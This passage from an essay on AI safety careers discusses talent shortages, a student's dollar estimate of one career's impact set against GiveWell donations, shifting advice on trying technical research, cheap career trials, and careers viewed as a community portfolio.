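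A junior researcher is fairly replaceable, because the number of supervisors determines the number of places. Someone who can supervise is much harder to replace, and makes room for several juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the job market, says that research managers are especially hard to find, and that they needn't be great researchers. It also reports shortages of security experts and experienced operations staff. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for.

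AI may make things harder for juniors. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI agents take over more of it. They found that experienced engineers got more out of these tools because they could tell when the code was bad.

### What is one early career worth?

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to put a price on a career in AI safety. The student was choosing between safety research and starting a company in order to donate the profits. The answer was that a typical graduate like them would do as much good in AI safety as a donor who gave $13.6 million to the charities GiveWell recommends. The estimate uses these inputs:

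| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A guess at the view of Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Fall in risk per doubling of all research so far | 5% | A forum comment that suggested 5–10% |
| Working years before AGI | 3.6 | Graduation in May 2029, AGI around 2033 |
| Productivity compared with the average researcher | 0.3 for two years, then 0.7 | Publication counts at Norwegian universities |
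| Share of the field's work | 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years | The two rows above, and the field's expected size |
| Share of her work that nobody else would do | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Births, and the risk of extinction from other causes |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

With logarithmic returns, 1.7 researcher-years remove 5% × 1.7 ÷ (0.69 × 15,000) of the risk, or about eight parts in a million. Multiplying this by the 0.75% risk and the 30% share gives a reduction in the chance of catastrophe of about 1.8 in 100 million. With 90 billion people at stake, that saves about 1,650 lives. Saving that many lives at $4,000 each would cost $6.6 million.

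This is only half of the student's $13.6 million. The post doesn't explain the difference, but the student's calculator may leave out an adjustment that the post describes. The post assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which implies about 165 billion future people. It halves that number because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the people now alive to get the 90 billion. Without the halving, the inputs produce about $12.7 million.

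The calculator also seems to contain a step that the post doesn't mention. According to the post, lowering the 5% to 3% cuts the donations needed to match the career from $5.1 million a year to $1 million. With simple logarithmic returns, the required donations would fall only to about $3.1 million a year.

The estimate depends much more on whom it counts. If it counts only the eight billion people now alive, the career saves about 150 lives, worth $0.6 million. More than 90% of the value therefore comes from future generations, although the student meant the estimate to be conservative enough to persuade sceptical friends.

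Spread over 3.6 years, $0.6 million is about $160,000 a year, or roughly $220,000 after the student's discount for what AI may do to malaria work. Few new graduates could donate that much, but a successful founder could. If each doubling removes 2% of the risk instead of 5%, the $220,000 drops to under $90,000, which some well-paid engineers could donate.

The student also left out the chance that safety research does harm. If 70% of its effects are good and 30% do equal harm, its value falls by another 60%. One commenter thought nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of how earlier safety work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating that harm.

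Other commenters asked why the student hadn't compared the career with donations to AI safety. The career adds 30% of 1.7 researcher-years by the student's inputs, or about half a year of an average researcher's work. If it costs $300,000 to employ such a researcher for a year, a donor could match the career for about $150,000. The donation would match it only if the money brought in a researcher who would otherwise have done something else, and METR's trouble with hiring suggests that it often wouldn't.

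The student makes the estimate too low by stopping the count in 2033, just as the graduate becomes experienced. If AGI came in 2039, she would have almost ten working years instead of 3.6, and would do about four times as much research. Her impact would probably rise too, but by less than that, because the field would have grown in the meantime.

### The advice to try technical research first

In 2022 a post on the EA Forum argued that many more people should at least try technical safety research, because careers differ enormously in how much good they do and people often can't tell whether they would excel at something until they try it. The post recommended that people start with whichever career would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and move to the next best only when they have evidence of poor fit.

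The author put technical AI safety at the top, partly because only 100 to 200 people were working on it full-time. The author was about 70% confident that more than half of the people starting careers in effective altruism should try it, usually for a few months.

In May 2023 the author withdrew the conclusion because AI governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so. They now thought most of these people should work on governance, through research, policy or advocacy, unless they had exceptional research talent or a very strong fit for something else. The author still stood by the method of starting with the most important option and ruling it out only for good reasons.

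The advice changed within about a year for reasons unrelated to personal fit. A student who responded to the post by spending six weeks on a research project would have lost little, but one who started a doctorate might have lost several years. When the ranking of jobs is this unstable, short trials and skills useful in several jobs are worth more than an early commitment.

Policy work isn't necessarily easier to get into. At MATS in 2026, the policy track was harder to enter than empirical research. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, there is little recent information on what policy organisations need, but they seem to want experienced political operators and people who understand both government and the technology. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, and many are in Washington or Brussels. A talented programmer from Nairobi might be better suited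 to policy than to research but still have no realistic way to get a US policy job.

### Cheap trials and motivation

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the shortest test and moving to a longer one only if the answer is still unclear. Reading about a job and talking to an AI model about it takes two to five hours. Conversations with a few people in the field, a second opinion from a friend and a book or two take about 24 more. The next step is a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or degree. An appendix to the 2022 post suggests another short test, spending at least six hours on an open problem in alignment. Someone who finds those hours among the worst of their week may not be suited to research.

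A commenter on that post estimated that a person who spends a year exploring careers gives up about 7% of her lifetime impact, assuming a 5% chance each year that AI makes her work irrelevant and productivity that grows quickly with experience. The year is worthwhile if it leads her to a career more than about 7% better. With a 5% yearly chance, the median date is about 14 years away, slightly later than Ord's. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, she would lose far more of her impact by exploring for a year, but a few weeks might still be worthwhile.

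Applying for jobs is also a way to test one's abilities, and 80,000 Hours recommends it because employers have seen many people succeed and fail. But applying can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reported spending 22 hours applying to MATS and getting no offer. Applicants for a single job may together spend thousands of hours applying, according to a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*.

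Rejection is also very weak evidence against an applicant. Suppose a fifth of applicants would be excellent, and a programme with MATS's 5.7% acceptance rate accepts 12% of those applicants and about 4% of the rest. A rejection then lowers the chance that an applicant would have been excellent from 20% to almost 19%. Even ten independent rejections would only halve it. An offer is much stronger evidence, raising the chance to about 42%.

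If she keeps applying, though, she may run out of money or lose heart first. *I got into AI at the worst time possible* is by someone who left a cybersecurity job in 2022 to train for alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and the neglected field the writer had been planning to enter since 2015 became crowded. Jobs drew 400 to 700 applications each, according to rejection letters. The writer admitted enjoying work on something that almost nobody else cared about, and found it hard to justify competing with talented people who would do the job anyway.

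One commenter thought safety was too crowded for most junior people, who might do better in a fairly harmless job elsewhere in AI. Another suggested protecting AI models from theft, work that suited the writer's background and that few people were doing. The second suggestion is a good example of looking for a better job within the same problem before leaving it.

Motivation affects how hard people work and how long they last. 80,000 Hours would almost never encourage someone to choose a career she dislikes, because success usually takes years. Short timelines weaken this argument slightly, since someone who expects AGI in three years needs to last only that long. But she still has to compete with people who find the subject fascinating, as a commenter on *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* points out. Enjoyment can also grow with skill, so boredom in the first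 week is a poor reason to quit.

### Careers as a portfolio

People who share a goal can do more good by dividing the work than by each taking the job they are best at. Suppose a project needs one researcher and one person to run operations. Amina would do 10 units of good in research and 8 in operations, while Ben would do 7 in research and 2 in operations. They achieve 12 units if Amina does the research and Ben runs operations, but 15 if they swap, so Amina should run operations even though she is the better researcher.

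This is why EA Forum's *Personal fit* entry notes that a career with lower personal fit can have a greater impact for the community if people can coordinate. Amina doesn't need to arrange anything with Ben if she gives up a research job that has 500 applicants, because someone nearly as good will take it. But if nobody else can do the job, she loses 10 units to gain 8.

A community can also take more risk than any one of its members. A new organisation with a one in ten chance of doing 50 units of good is worth more to the community than a safe job that does 3, and if twenty people each start one, a couple will probably succeed. But the rest will have spent years on something that failed, and some will have children or debts. Funders can make these risks easier to take by paying proper salaries and helping people find new jobs afterwards. Without that support, somebody with little money may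 be right to take the safe job.

Nobody assigns these roles, so each person has to guess what the community lacks. Jobs that stay open for months at a good salary are a better guide than the jobs people talk about most, which tend to be the popular ones. In AI safety, many of the jobs that stay open need people who have already managed a team, secured a network or worked in government. A 45-year-old hospital administrator who has never trained a model may therefore be harder to replace than a gifted student who has prepared for this work since school.
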